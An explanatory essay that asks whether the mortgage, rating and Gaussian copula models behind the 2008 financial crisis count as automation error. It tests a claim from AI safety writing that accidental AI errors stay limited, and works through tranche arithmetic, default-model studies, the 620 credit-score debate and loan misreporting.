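# Do the risk models behind the 2008 financial crisis count as automation error?

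## The claim about automated errors and the crisis of 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began when American borrowers stopped paying their home loans. Bonds built from those loans lost value, and the losses reached banks and insurers across the world. Some failed, and others survived only because governments rescued them. In the years before the crisis, financial firms had come to rely on computer models at nearly every step. Lenders used scoring programs to approve borrowers. Trading desks and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how safe the bonds were, the insurer AIG used one to judge the risk of covering them, and banks used another to limit what their traders could lose. The models turned out to be badly wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the damage they caused.

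The crisis also bears on a more general idea, the boundedness claim, which holds that when an automated system errs and nobody meant harm, the damage stays limited because the error is local and people can notice and correct it. Everyday experience supports this. When a program crashes, somebody complains and a programmer fixes it. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that a fixed bug stays fixed in ordinary software, but that the same isn't true of artificial intelligence (AI). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes a related but more careful claim, that it is "relatively implausible" that an AI system's mistake could by itself lead to severe harm. It argues that defenses against deliberate attackers should also stop accidents, and that safety engineering already keeps industrial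 accidents in check. It allows exceptions for research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology, and for military uses, where competition may push people to deploy a system despite extreme stakes.

Others expect the opposite. After the 1979 near-disaster at the Three Mile Island reactor, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that major accidents are almost unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply his argument to AI and conclude that such an accident is only a matter of time. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, expect accidents to do more harm as machine learning enters critical systems, including financial markets.

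The 2008 financial crisis is the obvious case to put to the optimists. Nobody designed the default models to cause bank failures, and the journalist Felix Salmon put the losses in the trillions of dollars. His Wired article *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon 2009) blames one formula for much of this, which is more than many economists would grant. But Shah and colleagues reserve the word "mistake" for a short run of outputs that directly causes harm. They classify unintended harms that build up slowly, with time in principle to counteract them, as "structural risks". They also count only incidents that significantly harm humanity as severe. A defender of the claim can therefore accept every fact about 2008 and still say that it was the wrong kind of event. Whether that reply works depends on what the models did and where in the chain of lending they did it.

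### From a mortgage to a trading book

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that the US government chartered to buy mortgages from local banks, accept only loans that meet limits on size and credit quality. A subprime mortgage falls below their credit standard. Subprime borrowers typically had a credit score under 620, a short credit history or some other mark against them. Coval, Jurek and Stafford report in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22 percent of all new mortgages.

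The lender usually sold the loan on. A Wall Street bank would gather thousands of loans in a shell company that existed only to own them and pass on the monthly payments, and the shell would sell investors bonds called mortgage-backed securities. If every bond took an equal share of the payments, each would be exactly as risky as the average loan in the pool, and nobody would have gained much. So the shell issued the bonds in tranches, slices that bear losses in a fixed order. The lowest slice takes every loss until it has nothing left, then the next slice up starts to lose. Rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds from triple-A downward, gave the top slices their best grade. As Salmon explains, investors trusted those slices because they could not see how hundreds of homeowners would all default at once. They expected that if one person lost a job and another fell ill, everybody else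 would keep paying.

Suppose, using numbers from a simulation by Coval and colleagues, that a pool holds 100 loans of $1 each and that a defaulted loan still returns half its value when the lender sells the house. The junior slice takes the first $6 of losses, the middle slice the next $6, and the senior slice the remaining $88. Middle slices had modest ratings and were harder to sell, so banks repackaged them in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of bonds or loans that is funded by selling slices, or tranches, of its own. A bank could buy middle slices from, say, 40 mortgage pools and divide the new pool at the same points, 6 and 12 percent. Most of this second pool then counted as senior, although it was made up of middle slices.

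The table shows what each slice loses as more borrowers default. Its last column supposes that all 40 pools do equally badly.

| Loans in default, of 100 | Loss to the pool | Junior slice loses | Middle slice loses | Senior slice loses | Senior slice of the CDO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | $7 | 100% | 17% | 0 | 5% |
| 18 | $9 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 43% |
| 24 | $12 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
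| 30 | $15 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

At 24 defaults the original senior slice has lost nothing, but the senior slice of the CDO is worthless. The middle slice is so thin that once losses reach it, a few more dollars wipe it out, and a pool made entirely of such slices contains no safer assets. The safety of its top tranche therefore depended on the 40 pools not going bad together.

The likelihood of the lower rows depends on the default correlation, the degree to which borrowers or bonds default together. The simulation gives each loan a 5 percent chance of default over five years, so on average 5 loans in the pool fail. If borrowers default independently, 24 failures practically never happen. If they all default together or not at all, every slice of the pool carries the same 5 percent risk and the slicing achieves nothing. Reality lies somewhere between these extremes. Coval and colleagues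 set the correlation at 0.20 inside each pool and at zero between pools. With those settings, the middle slice had about a 2 percent chance of taking any loss and earned the lowest investment-grade rating, while the CDO's senior slice had a chance of loss that rounds to zero and earned triple-A.

Nobody could look up the true correlation, because subprime lending on this scale was new and had little history of defaults to measure. The pools also overlapped in where and when their loans were made, and a nationwide fall in house prices would hit all of them. The arithmetic in every row of the table is correct, and a computer would get it right every time. The danger lay in the estimates people gave the computer of how often the bottom rows would occur.

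CDOs built from other sliced-up securities made up 55 percent of the total by 2006, up from 2.6 percent in 1998, according to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Of these, mortgage CDOs, whose pools consist largely of tranches of mortgage-backed securities, matter most for 2008.

A bank's trading book holds assets it intends to resell and revalues daily, while its banking book holds loans it intends to keep. In the last step, a bank that had assembled a CDO sold what slices it could and often kept much of the super-senior tranche, the last slice to bear losses. That tranche paid little interest, so few outsiders wanted it, and the banks regarded it as almost riskless. It rarely traded, so there was often no market price for the daily update, and banks used a model's estimate instead. Some banks also bought protection through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a named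 debt defaults in return for a regular premium. AIG sold a great many of them.

### From falling prices to the autumn of 2008

The unwinding took a little over two years.

- Mid-2006: US house prices peak after a long boom and begin to fall. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing find that they owe more than the house is worth.
- April 2007: New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, files for bankruptcy.
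- June to August 2007: two hedge funds that the investment bank Bear Stearns ran, both full of subprime CDOs, collapse. The rating agencies start to downgrade subprime bonds in bulk. On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas stops withdrawals from three funds because it can no longer value what they hold.
- Late 2007: Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and UBS announce write-downs in the billions, mostly on mortgage CDOs.
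- March 16, 2008: JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy Bear Stearns, with financing from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- September 7, 2008: the US government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
- September 15, 2008: the investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy.
- September 16, 2008: the Federal Reserve agrees to lend AIG up to $85 billion.
- October 3, 2008: Congress passes a $700 billion rescue program for the banks.

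The market for the bonds collapsed well before Lehman failed. Coval and colleagues report that issuance of structured finance products fell from about $100 billion a quarter between late 2006 and mid-2007 to under $5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2008. An index of 20 subprime bonds rated BBB, roughly the middle slice of the example, had once traded above 98 cents on the dollar but was at about 5 cents in August 2008.

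This failure was slow compared with a software crash. Anyone who wanted to correct a model had months to do so, and prices for at least some of the bonds were public.

### Automation and the ways it goes wrong

Whether these models count as automation depends on how their function is described. The usual definition comes from the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 that automation is a machine agent, usually a computer, executing "a function that was previously carried out by a human" (quoted in full in Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013), *What to Automate*). A scoring program that replaces a loan officer plainly fits. A model of the joint default of thousands of mortgages fits less easily, since no clerk ever did that calculation by hand. According to Salmon, before such models existed, investors were comfortable with mortgage pools only when Fannie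 Mae or Freddie Mac guaranteed them. But it seems more sensible to describe the function broadly, as judging whether a bond is safe, which people had done for a century before computers took over a large part of it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, gives a stricter definition, which requires the "independent accomplishment" of the function by a device or system. The word "independent" raises the question of whether software decides or only advises. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts automated functions into gathering information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to different degrees. A program that approves a mortgage with no human review selects the decision, while one that gives a trader an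 estimated loss only analyzes information, and the trader may ignore the estimate.

In finance, however, advice often comes with a rule attached. If a pension fund may buy only bonds above a certain rating, the model that produces the rating more or less determines the purchase, whoever signs the order. The same is true of a bank that must hold capital in proportion to a number its own software produces. So what the software's makers called its output matters less than whether anyone with the authority to depart from it ever did. Research on automation also covers people who follow advice too readily. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and attribute failures of monitoring and biased decisions to it.

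An automation error is harm that follows when software carries out a rule or calculation and the result differs from what its operators intended. The definition covers any cause of that difference, but two causes need separate names.

A coding error makes a program compute something other than what its designers specified. The Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, is a clear example. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, recounts how a timing error made the battery's computer less precise the longer it ran. As a result, in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, the battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the fault and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long without a restart.

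A model error is a wrong assumption, a wrong input or a use outside the range for which the model holds. The program does what its designers asked. Setting the correlation between mortgage pools at zero when a national slump can hit them all is a model error, and checking the code would not reveal it. This matters for the boundedness claim because a tester can compare a program with its specification at any time, but a wrong assumption about house prices may look fine until prices fall. An accident can also involve both a coding error and a model error. At Dhahran the code was faulty, and the crew was using the machine in a way that its engineers had not expected.

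### Five questions for six models

The evidence comes from six models from the crisis years: the software that scored and approved mortgages; the Gaussian copula, a formula trading desks used to combine separate default risks into one; the rating agencies' models for mortgage CDOs; AIG's model for the swaps it sold; value-at-risk, a bank's estimate of the loss it should exceed only on rare days; and Moody's program for rating CPDOs, a leveraged credit product. The same questions apply to each.

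- What did the software decide, and could a person overrule it? If somebody could and did so freely, the case for calling the outcome an automation error weakens.
- Did the fault lie in the code, the assumptions, the inputs or the use? More than one answer is possible.
- Who knew, and when? The boundedness claim counts on people noticing. Dhahran is a warning that noticing may not be enough, so it also matters whether the people who knew could act, and whether they had any reason to want to.
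- What did it cost, and whom? A loss that stays with the firm that ran the model is local in the sense the claim needs. One that a taxpayer or a foreign bank ends up bearing isn't.
- What stopped it? Perhaps somebody found the error and repaired the model. Or perhaps the market for the bonds collapsed, in which case nobody corrected anything and the model merely ran out of bonds to misjudge.

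## Software that scored and approved mortgages

An automated underwriting system reads a loan application and returns a decision, often with an interest rate. It does the work that loan officers did by going through pay slips and bank statements and talking to the applicant.

The program works from a few facts, including the applicant's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the applicant's income and how much proof of that income the lender asked for. The credit score ranks people by how likely they are to have credit trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, over the next two years. It ignores income and savings. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan as a share of the house's value, partly makes up for this because people with savings tend to borrow less against the house. On a "stated income" loan, the applicant gave an income figure without proof. Rajan, Seru and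 Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, report that loans with limited or no documents rose from about 25 percent of the subprime mortgages in their data in 1997 to about 45 percent in 2006.

To turn these facts into a decision, a statistician fits a formula to data on old loans and whether they defaulted. The traditional formula is a logistic regression, which multiplies each characteristic of the loan by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a probability of default, e^z / (1 + e^z). A second program uses this probability to approve or reject the application and set the price. According to *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), this can happen almost instantly for a credit card. With a mortgage, somebody also has to value the house, which kept a person in the process.

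Subprime lenders still left much of their underwriting to software. The Real Deal's *Subprime's own HAL 9000* (2007), a summary of a New York Times report, describes software that assessed borrowers in seconds without paper copies of their income statements, and loosely estimates that automated underwriting produced as much as 40 percent of subprime loans. A former lender wrote in HousingWire that most lenders had an automated underwriting system by 2004, and that the best systems could make exceptions to the lender's guidelines automatically.

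But people chose what the software counted. According to ABA Journal's *Subprime Crisis Spotlights #1 Lender*, until 2006 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, set its computers to leave out applicants' cash reserves so that its sales staff would offer people more expensive loans. If that report is right, the program did what Countrywide wanted, and the harm to those customers doesn't meet the definition of an automation error.

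In a plain case of model error, other lenders used programs on loans the programs weren't designed for. Calculated Risk (2007), a blog on housing finance, describes how lenders ran very large loans and loans with little documentation through Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems. The firms buying these loans added their own rules on top.

### Why the default models fell short

Rajan and colleagues built a formula of this kind to test how well it held up. They say it resembles the model the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) used, though it was not any lender's program. They fitted it on subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation as inputs. They then kept the weights fixed and used the formula to predict which loans made between 2001 and 2006 would default within 24 months.

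The formula predicted too few defaults in every year, and the gap widened. It predicted that about 6 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. A fall in house prices can't explain the difference, because the national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, after the 24-month period for these loans had ended.

Rajan and colleagues think lenders had changed because they were selling more of their loans. Most of what a loan officer learns about an applicant is hard to prove to anyone else, such as that the job looks shaky or the appraiser has been generous. A lender that keeps the loan has a reason to pay for this "soft information". A lender that sells the loan to be turned into bonds (securitization) does not, because the investor can't check the information and won't pay for it. The share of new subprime loans that were securitized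 rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people apply with identical scores and down payments, and 15 of them would default. A loan officer spots 10 of the 15 and turns them away. The records then show 5 defaults among 90 loans, under 6 percent, and a statistician fits the formula to that. Later the lender stops interviewing applicants, and all 100 get loans. The entries on their forms are the same as before, so the formula still predicts a default rate under 6 percent, but 15 percent default because the low rate had depended on the loan officer's judgment, which nobody recorded.

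Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A pattern measured in past behavior stops holding when people have reason to behave differently. The evidence that this happened here is indirect, because databases don't record soft information, but several findings support it. In 1997 the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3 percent of the variation in subprime interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50 percent, which suggests that lenders were relying less on other information. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for poorly documented loans, where a loan officer's knowledge should matter most. When Rajan and colleagues ran the same test on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the average error was close to zero.

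Falling house prices mattered for the last loans of the boom. The table gives the average gap between actual and predicted defaults, in percentage points.

| How Rajan and colleagues fitted the model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| On loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| On all loans from 1997 up to the year before | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| The same, with the later change in house prices as an input | 4.9 | 6.1 |

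Even the second row uses the full record of loans made in 2005, which a lender in 2006 could not have had because those loans had until 2007 to default. With the data from the future used in the third row, roughly half the error remains.

Kiefer and Mayock don't accept securitization as the explanation. They repeated the exercise on millions of loans made between 2004 and 2016, including years after 2008 when private firms had almost stopped turning mortgages into bonds. The models still failed. A model fitted on home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults for 2007 loans, and one fitted on the 2007 loans predicted 363 percent too many for 2015 loans. A more flexible machine learning method usually did worse. They attribute the failures to the economy continuing to change after a model is fitted.

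These results show that a default model can go badly wrong without any change in what loan officers do. They don't rule out that loan officers contributed to the errors before 2007. A worsening economy can't easily explain the errors on loans made in 2004, because house prices rose and unemployment fell over the next two years. Loan officers' behavior and the economy probably each explain part of the errors. In either case, the code worked correctly, and the mistake was assuming that future borrowers would behave like past ones.

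### The jump at a score of 620

A more direct test of whether selling loans made lenders careless uses credit scores. Borrowers who score 621 hardly differ from those who score 619, so if their loans turn out very differently, the cause must be how lenders treated them. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) applied this test to subprime loans in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb that made loans easier to sell if the borrower's score was just above 620. Loans just above that line should have been slightly safer than those just below it, but they defaulted more. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans. They found the effect only where soft information mattered.

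Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the first step, arguing that the line at 620 came from underwriting rules. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published research showing that about half of defaults came from borrowers below 620, as The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* recounts. The two companies then told lenders to look harder at applications under that score, and enforced this partly through their software. Closer scrutiny below the line screens out bad borrowers there, so defaults jump just above it even if lenders don't care whether they can sell the loans. The rival account also depends on a jump in sales at 620. Bubb and Kaufman found that among loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not.

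Keys and colleagues answered that this criticism mixed two markets, and that private buyers had used the 620 line only for loans with low documentation. In the later *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) again found an effect on screening for low-documentation subprime loans, through both how many loans lenders sold and how quickly they sold them. Their claim has therefore narrowed to the riskiest part of the market, where it looks reasonably strong. The jump at 620 is much weaker evidence about mortgages in general than it first seemed.

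The dispute matters less for automation because, on both accounts, how closely a person examined an application depended on whether its credit score was above or below a cutoff. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, this was a sensible way to ration loan officers' time, and the higher defaults above 620 were a downside.

### What the models predicted once they had the right house prices

In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) partly defend the default models. They split the growth of foreclosures into two factors, df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt), where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. Forecasters could have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to prices (df/dp) or how prices would change (dp/dt).

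To test the first, they fitted standard default models to data up to 2004, as an analyst in 2005 could have done. One dataset covered subprime loans across the country, almost all of them made while house prices were rising. The other followed homeowners in Massachusetts from the late 1980s, through an earlier fall in prices. They found that anyone who knew how prices would move would have forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007 on. The loan data gave too mild a forecast because a struggling borrower who refinances twice and then defaults shows up as two loans repaid in full and one failure. The Massachusetts data counted the same person as one foreclosure, but the industry doesn't seem to have used those records much.

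The forecasts failed on the second factor. In August 2005 analysts at a large investment bank estimated that a typical subprime deal would lose 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent over its life, a scenario they called "meltdown". When Gerardi and colleagues wrote, the market price of such bonds implied losses of 18.3 percent. But the analysts gave the meltdown a probability of only 5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a price rise of 5 percent and 15 percent for a rise of 11 percent. A 17 percent loss with a probability of 5 percent adds less than one percentage point to the expected loss, so the correct warning had little effect on the figure buyers cared about.

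The match between 17 and 18.3 makes the analysts' forecast look a little better than it was. House prices eventually fell by almost a third nationwide, so the analysts had described a much milder downturn than the one that came. It's also unclear exactly what they assumed. Econlib (2013) quotes a passage that seems to concern the same report and attributes it to Lehman Brothers. According to that passage, the scenario had prices falling by 5 percent a year in the near term, and flat prices alone would have brought losses of 11.1 percent.

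Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty was mostly about house prices and much less about lending quality. They admit that their own models often predicted too few defaults. They can't tell whether lending standards had slipped in ways no dataset recorded or their formula had misjudged how sharply defaults rise as prices fall. Their findings are therefore compatible with the half of the error that Rajan and colleagues could not remove, and the two papers disagree more about emphasis than about facts. For the loans of 2005 and 2006, a wrong forecast of house prices did the most damage. People made that forecast and entered it into models that would have predicted alarming numbers of defaults if given a more pessimistic one.

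### False data

All of this assumes that the figures in the loan files were true, and many weren't. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors about mortgages with credit bureau records. In 7 to 14 percent of loans, the sellers gave false information about the borrower's stake in the house. Sellers often left out a second lien, a further loan secured on the same house, so the recorded loan-to-value ratio was too low. Loans with such false entries defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans, and every reputable seller's bonds included some.

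Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, found a far higher figure. About 48 percent of the loans they examined showed at least one of three signs of misreporting: a hidden second lien, an investor posing as an owner who would live in the house, or an inflated appraisal. These loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. The wider definition, which includes appraisals, explains some of the difference between the two studies, and the data may explain more. The Atlanta Fed (2013), a regional branch of the US central bank, noted that the credit bureau records missed second liens about as often as the investors' files did, and thought the public records that Griffin and Maturana used were cleaner.

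Even the appraisal, which still needed a person, was often a formality. In *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, Kruger and Maturana (2021) found that the appraised value exactly equaled the price in 45 percent of home purchases and was almost never lower. When the two were equal, the loan-to-value ratio that went into the software was simply based on the price the buyer had agreed to pay.

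Whether the false data reached the approval software or only the investors depends on when it entered the file. Piskorski and colleagues think this usually happened late, after the lender had made its decision. In that case, the lender's program may have had correct figures, while the models that investors and rating agencies ran later used false ones. Griffin and Maturana found that two-thirds of the hidden second liens came from the same lender as the main loan, so that lender could hardly have been unaware of them. But Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that over 40 percent of second liens were underreported on loans that lenders kept, and they place the misreporting at an early stage. A lender has no obvious motive to deceive itself, so some of this must have been carelessness.

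Misreporting may also have contributed to the error in forecasting house prices. In ZIP codes with many misreporting lenders, prices rose 75 percent more from 2003 to 2006 than elsewhere and fell 90 percent more from 2007 to 2012, according to Griffin and Maturana (2016) in *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?*. If they are right, the bad loans pushed up the prices that made the next loans look safe. Gerardi and colleagues deliberately left that possibility open, and because of it nobody can neatly divide the blame between false data and a bad price forecast.

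### The five questions

People could overrule the software, and lenders had set its cutoffs and decided what to leave out. Lenders were under pressure to approve more loans. *New Century Update* (Tanta, 2007) quotes a Washington Post report in which traders said that in 2005 banks were competing so hard for loans from the subprime lender New Century that many felt they had to loosen their standards and send back fewer bad loans to win the auctions. The program made many individual decisions alone, but under a policy that managers could have changed at any time.

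None of the studies found a coding error. The faults were an outdated picture of borrowers, optimistic assumptions about house prices, false data, and programs used for purposes they weren't built for. All of these count as model error except deliberate falsification, which is harder to classify. From the investor's side it is a wrong input, but whoever entered it usually did so on purpose.

Many people knew part of this. The analysts of 2005 knew what falling prices would do. Some lenders evidently knew that their files were wrong, since Piskorski and colleagues, quoted in Kling's *The New Fraud Paper*, found higher interest rates on misreported loans, though not nearly high enough to cover the risk. The complaint about the software itself reached the newspapers in March 2007, after most of the loans had been made. Nicolas Retsinas of Harvard said that the software's reliance on the credit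 score had "obscured the other important things, like is the income actually there" (Calculated Risk, 2007, *Housing*).

The losses spread beyond the firms that ran the programs. A buyer could usually return a loan only if it defaulted within about three months, and after that the bondholders took the loss. The Center for Public Integrity (2009) counted at least $75.9 billion in high-interest loans made by New Century alone between 2005 and 2007. Borrowers also lost their homes, and how much the wider economy lost because of these programs is harder to calculate.

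The lending stopped for lack of buyers. Investors turned down more and more of New Century's loans, and it stopped taking applications on March 8, 2007. Later that month, more than twenty subprime lenders had closed, according to the California Senate Banking, Finance & Insurance Committee (2007). In November 2007, seven months after New Century went bankrupt, S&P corrected a model, raising the defaults it predicted for loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

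## The Gaussian copula on bank trading desks

A scoring program estimates how likely one borrower is to default. The value of a tranche also depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together, and in the 2000s most trading desks got that estimate from the Gaussian copula. Salmon blames this formula for the crisis, but the desks that used it most dealt mainly in CDOs made of company debt, not mortgages, which weakens his case.

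### From loan pools to broken hearts

*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) draws on technical papers and interviews to trace the first version of the formula to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who had worked at Wells Fargo. In 1983 he joined a new firm, Diversified Corporate Loans. Banks often had too many loans in one region or industry, and the firm wanted them to swap some of these for shares in a much larger pool. To set fair terms, Vasicek needed to know the chance that many loans in the pool would fail at once. The banks weren't interested, but he worked out the mathematics between 1987 and 1991.

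Vasicek used the economist Robert Merton's model of default, in which a company fails when its assets fall too far in value. Different companies' assets tend to rise and fall together because they all depend on the general economy. Vasicek had almost no data on how closely they moved together, so he chose the most familiar kind of dependence, that of the normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve.

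He didn't publish the result at the time, but photocopies circulated. In 1997 the bank J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, a program for measuring credit risk that was based on the same mathematics. Each company could have its own probability of default, which meant no formula could give the answer. So the program drew correlated random numbers, counted the defaults they implied, and repeated this up to hundreds of thousands of times. Like Vasicek's formula, CreditMetrics covered one fixed period and did not account for when in that period a company failed.

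David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training, needed to model when companies would default. In the mid-1990s he worked for the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, whose traders might buy protection on a Korean bank from a Japanese one and then worry that both would fail together. He recounts in an interview (Puccetti and Scherer, 2018, *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*) that he first let each company's risk of default vary randomly over time, but this model didn't match market prices and was too slow for the computers of the day. He then remembered a former colleague's work on annuities.

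Some annuities pay until both members of a couple have died. Insurers usually assumed that the two deaths were unrelated, although the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, an effect known as broken heart syndrome. Li's former colleague Jacques Carriere and two co-authors accounted for this with a copula, which lowered the calculated value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent. A copula is a function C that turns separate probabilities into a joint one. If F(x) is the probability that the wife dies by age x, and G(y) the probability that the husband dies by age y, then C(F(x), G(y)) is the probability that both happen. The insurer can keep its two mortality tables and choose the link between the deaths separately.

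Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, modeled companies' defaults like spouses' deaths. He argued that the earlier practice of measuring default correlation over a fixed period, such as a year, was arbitrary. For a couple who are both 50, whether one dies within a year has very little to do with whether the other does, but both are certain to die within a century, so the correlation depends on the period chosen. Li instead measured the correlation between survival times. He derived each company's survival curve from the market prices of its debt and joined the curves with a copula.

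The paper lists several copulas, and Li says he wasn't recommending the Gaussian one in particular. But he had shown that CreditMetrics was equivalent to a Gaussian copula, so banks already knew it under another name. The Gaussian copula was also easy to program, and its correlation had an economic meaning.

### The formula step by step

The version that trading desks adopted has a single source of dependence. Give each company i in a pool a score A that represents the change in the value of its assets:

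A_i = √ρ · M + √(1−ρ) · Z_i

M is the state of the economy, which affects every company, and Z_i is company i's own luck. M and all the Z_i are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so each score also has variance 1, and the correlation between any two companies' scores is ρ.

A company defaults if its score falls below a cutoff c. If every company has the same default probability p, then c = N⁻¹(p), where N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.02, c is about −2.05.

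Now suppose the economy turns out to be in state m. A company then defaults if its own luck Z_i is below (c − √ρ·m) / √(1−ρ), which has probability

p(m) = N((N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·m) / √(1−ρ)).

If ρ is 0.3, for example, 0.7 percent of companies default in an average economy (m = 0) and almost 13 percent default when m = −2.

With the economy fixed, only the companies' own luck remains, and this is independent from one company to the next. In a very large pool it averages out, so the share L of companies that default is almost exactly p(m). That leaves M as the only source of uncertainty. The share is at most x whenever p(M) ≤ x, and rearranging this gives M ≥ (N⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·N⁻¹(x)) / √ρ. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, the probability of this is

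P[L ≤ x] = N((√(1−ρ)·N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ).

This is Vasicek's large-pool formula. Li's version adds the timing of defaults. A program converts each score into a percentile, N(A_i). It then uses that company's survival curve to find the date by which the same percentage of such companies would have defaulted.

The table uses the large-pool formula with p = 0.02, roughly the chance that a company with a low investment-grade rating defaults within five years.

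| Correlation ρ | At most 1% of the pool defaults | More than 10% defaults | More than 30% defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.02% | practically never |
| 0.3 | 58% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

In every row, an average of 2 percent of the pool defaults. Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.3 makes it about 200 times as likely that more than a tenth of the pool defaults, although no individual company becomes riskier. It also makes it more likely that almost nobody defaults, which is good for whoever holds the bottom tranche. At 0.99 the pool behaves almost like a single loan.

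### Why joint disasters come out too rare

A Gaussian copula can have a sizable correlation and still treat the worst outcomes as nearly unrelated. When two companies' scores have a correlation of 0.3 and one company's result is in its worst 10 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that the other's is too. For the worst 1 percent the probability is 5.6 percent, and for the worst 0.1 percent it is 1.5 percent. It keeps falling toward zero as the results get worse, a property statisticians call tail independence. In a financial crisis, people fear the opposite, that extreme losses will happen together.

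The t copula instead divides the same scores by √(W/ν), where W is a random number (chi-squared with ν degrees of freedom) that every company shares. Occasionally W is very small, which moves every score far from zero at once. With ν = 4 and the same correlation of 0.3, the probability that the second company shares the first one's disaster levels off at about 16 percent as the disaster becomes more extreme.

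Quants, the mathematicians who build models for banks, knew about the problem with the Gaussian copula's tails. According to Li, a group at Lehman Brothers promoted the t copula for a couple of years, but users found that it made little difference to the value of CDO tranches. One likely reason is that desks adjusted ρ until the model gave the market price, instead of estimating it from past defaults. A Gaussian copula with an adjusted ρ can usually match the price that a t copula would give. If so, comparing prices, which was the test desks cared about, could not show them what was wrong with the tails.

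### Running the model backwards

In the early 2000s banks began to sell synthetic single-tranche CDOs, contracts that pay the client as if the client owned one tranche of a pool of loans, although nobody has bought the loans. The bank had to protect itself for the five to ten years that the contract lasted. It used credit default swaps on every company in the imaginary pool and often adjusted the amounts daily.

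Simulating all of this was slow, taking more than forty hours at one bank. Banks couldn't always add computers, because the air conditioning could not remove the heat and parts of London's financial district were short of electricity. The one-factor version was attractive because it needed no simulation. It treats defaults as independent once the state of the economy is fixed, so a program can add up the results for different states.

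In 2003 and 2004 the banks also set up markets in standardized tranches of a fixed list of companies, such as 125 North American firms with investment-grade ratings. Because these tranches had public prices, a trader could now enter a price into the model and find the value of ρ that would produce it. Traders call this value the implied correlation, and they started to discuss it as if they could buy and sell it.

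For some middle tranches, using the model to find the correlation from a price gave two answers, or none. In the table, the chance that more than 10 percent of the pool defaults rises with the correlation and then falls, so a chance of 3.7 percent fits correlations of both 0.3 and about 0.94. A team at J.P. Morgan got around this by working out prices for tranches that all start at the bottom of the pool, covering the first 6 percent of losses, the first 9 percent, and so on. A higher correlation always makes such a tranche safer, so no price fits two correlations. By 2005 this "base correlation" method was the standard in investment banks.

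Another persistent problem was that the super-senior tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones, although correlation is supposed to be a property of the pool and therefore the same for every tranche. Traders called this the correlation skew. In their companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) quote one participant's explanation that the model might put the fair return on a super-senior tranche at 0.03 percent a year, but no investor would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.10 percent.

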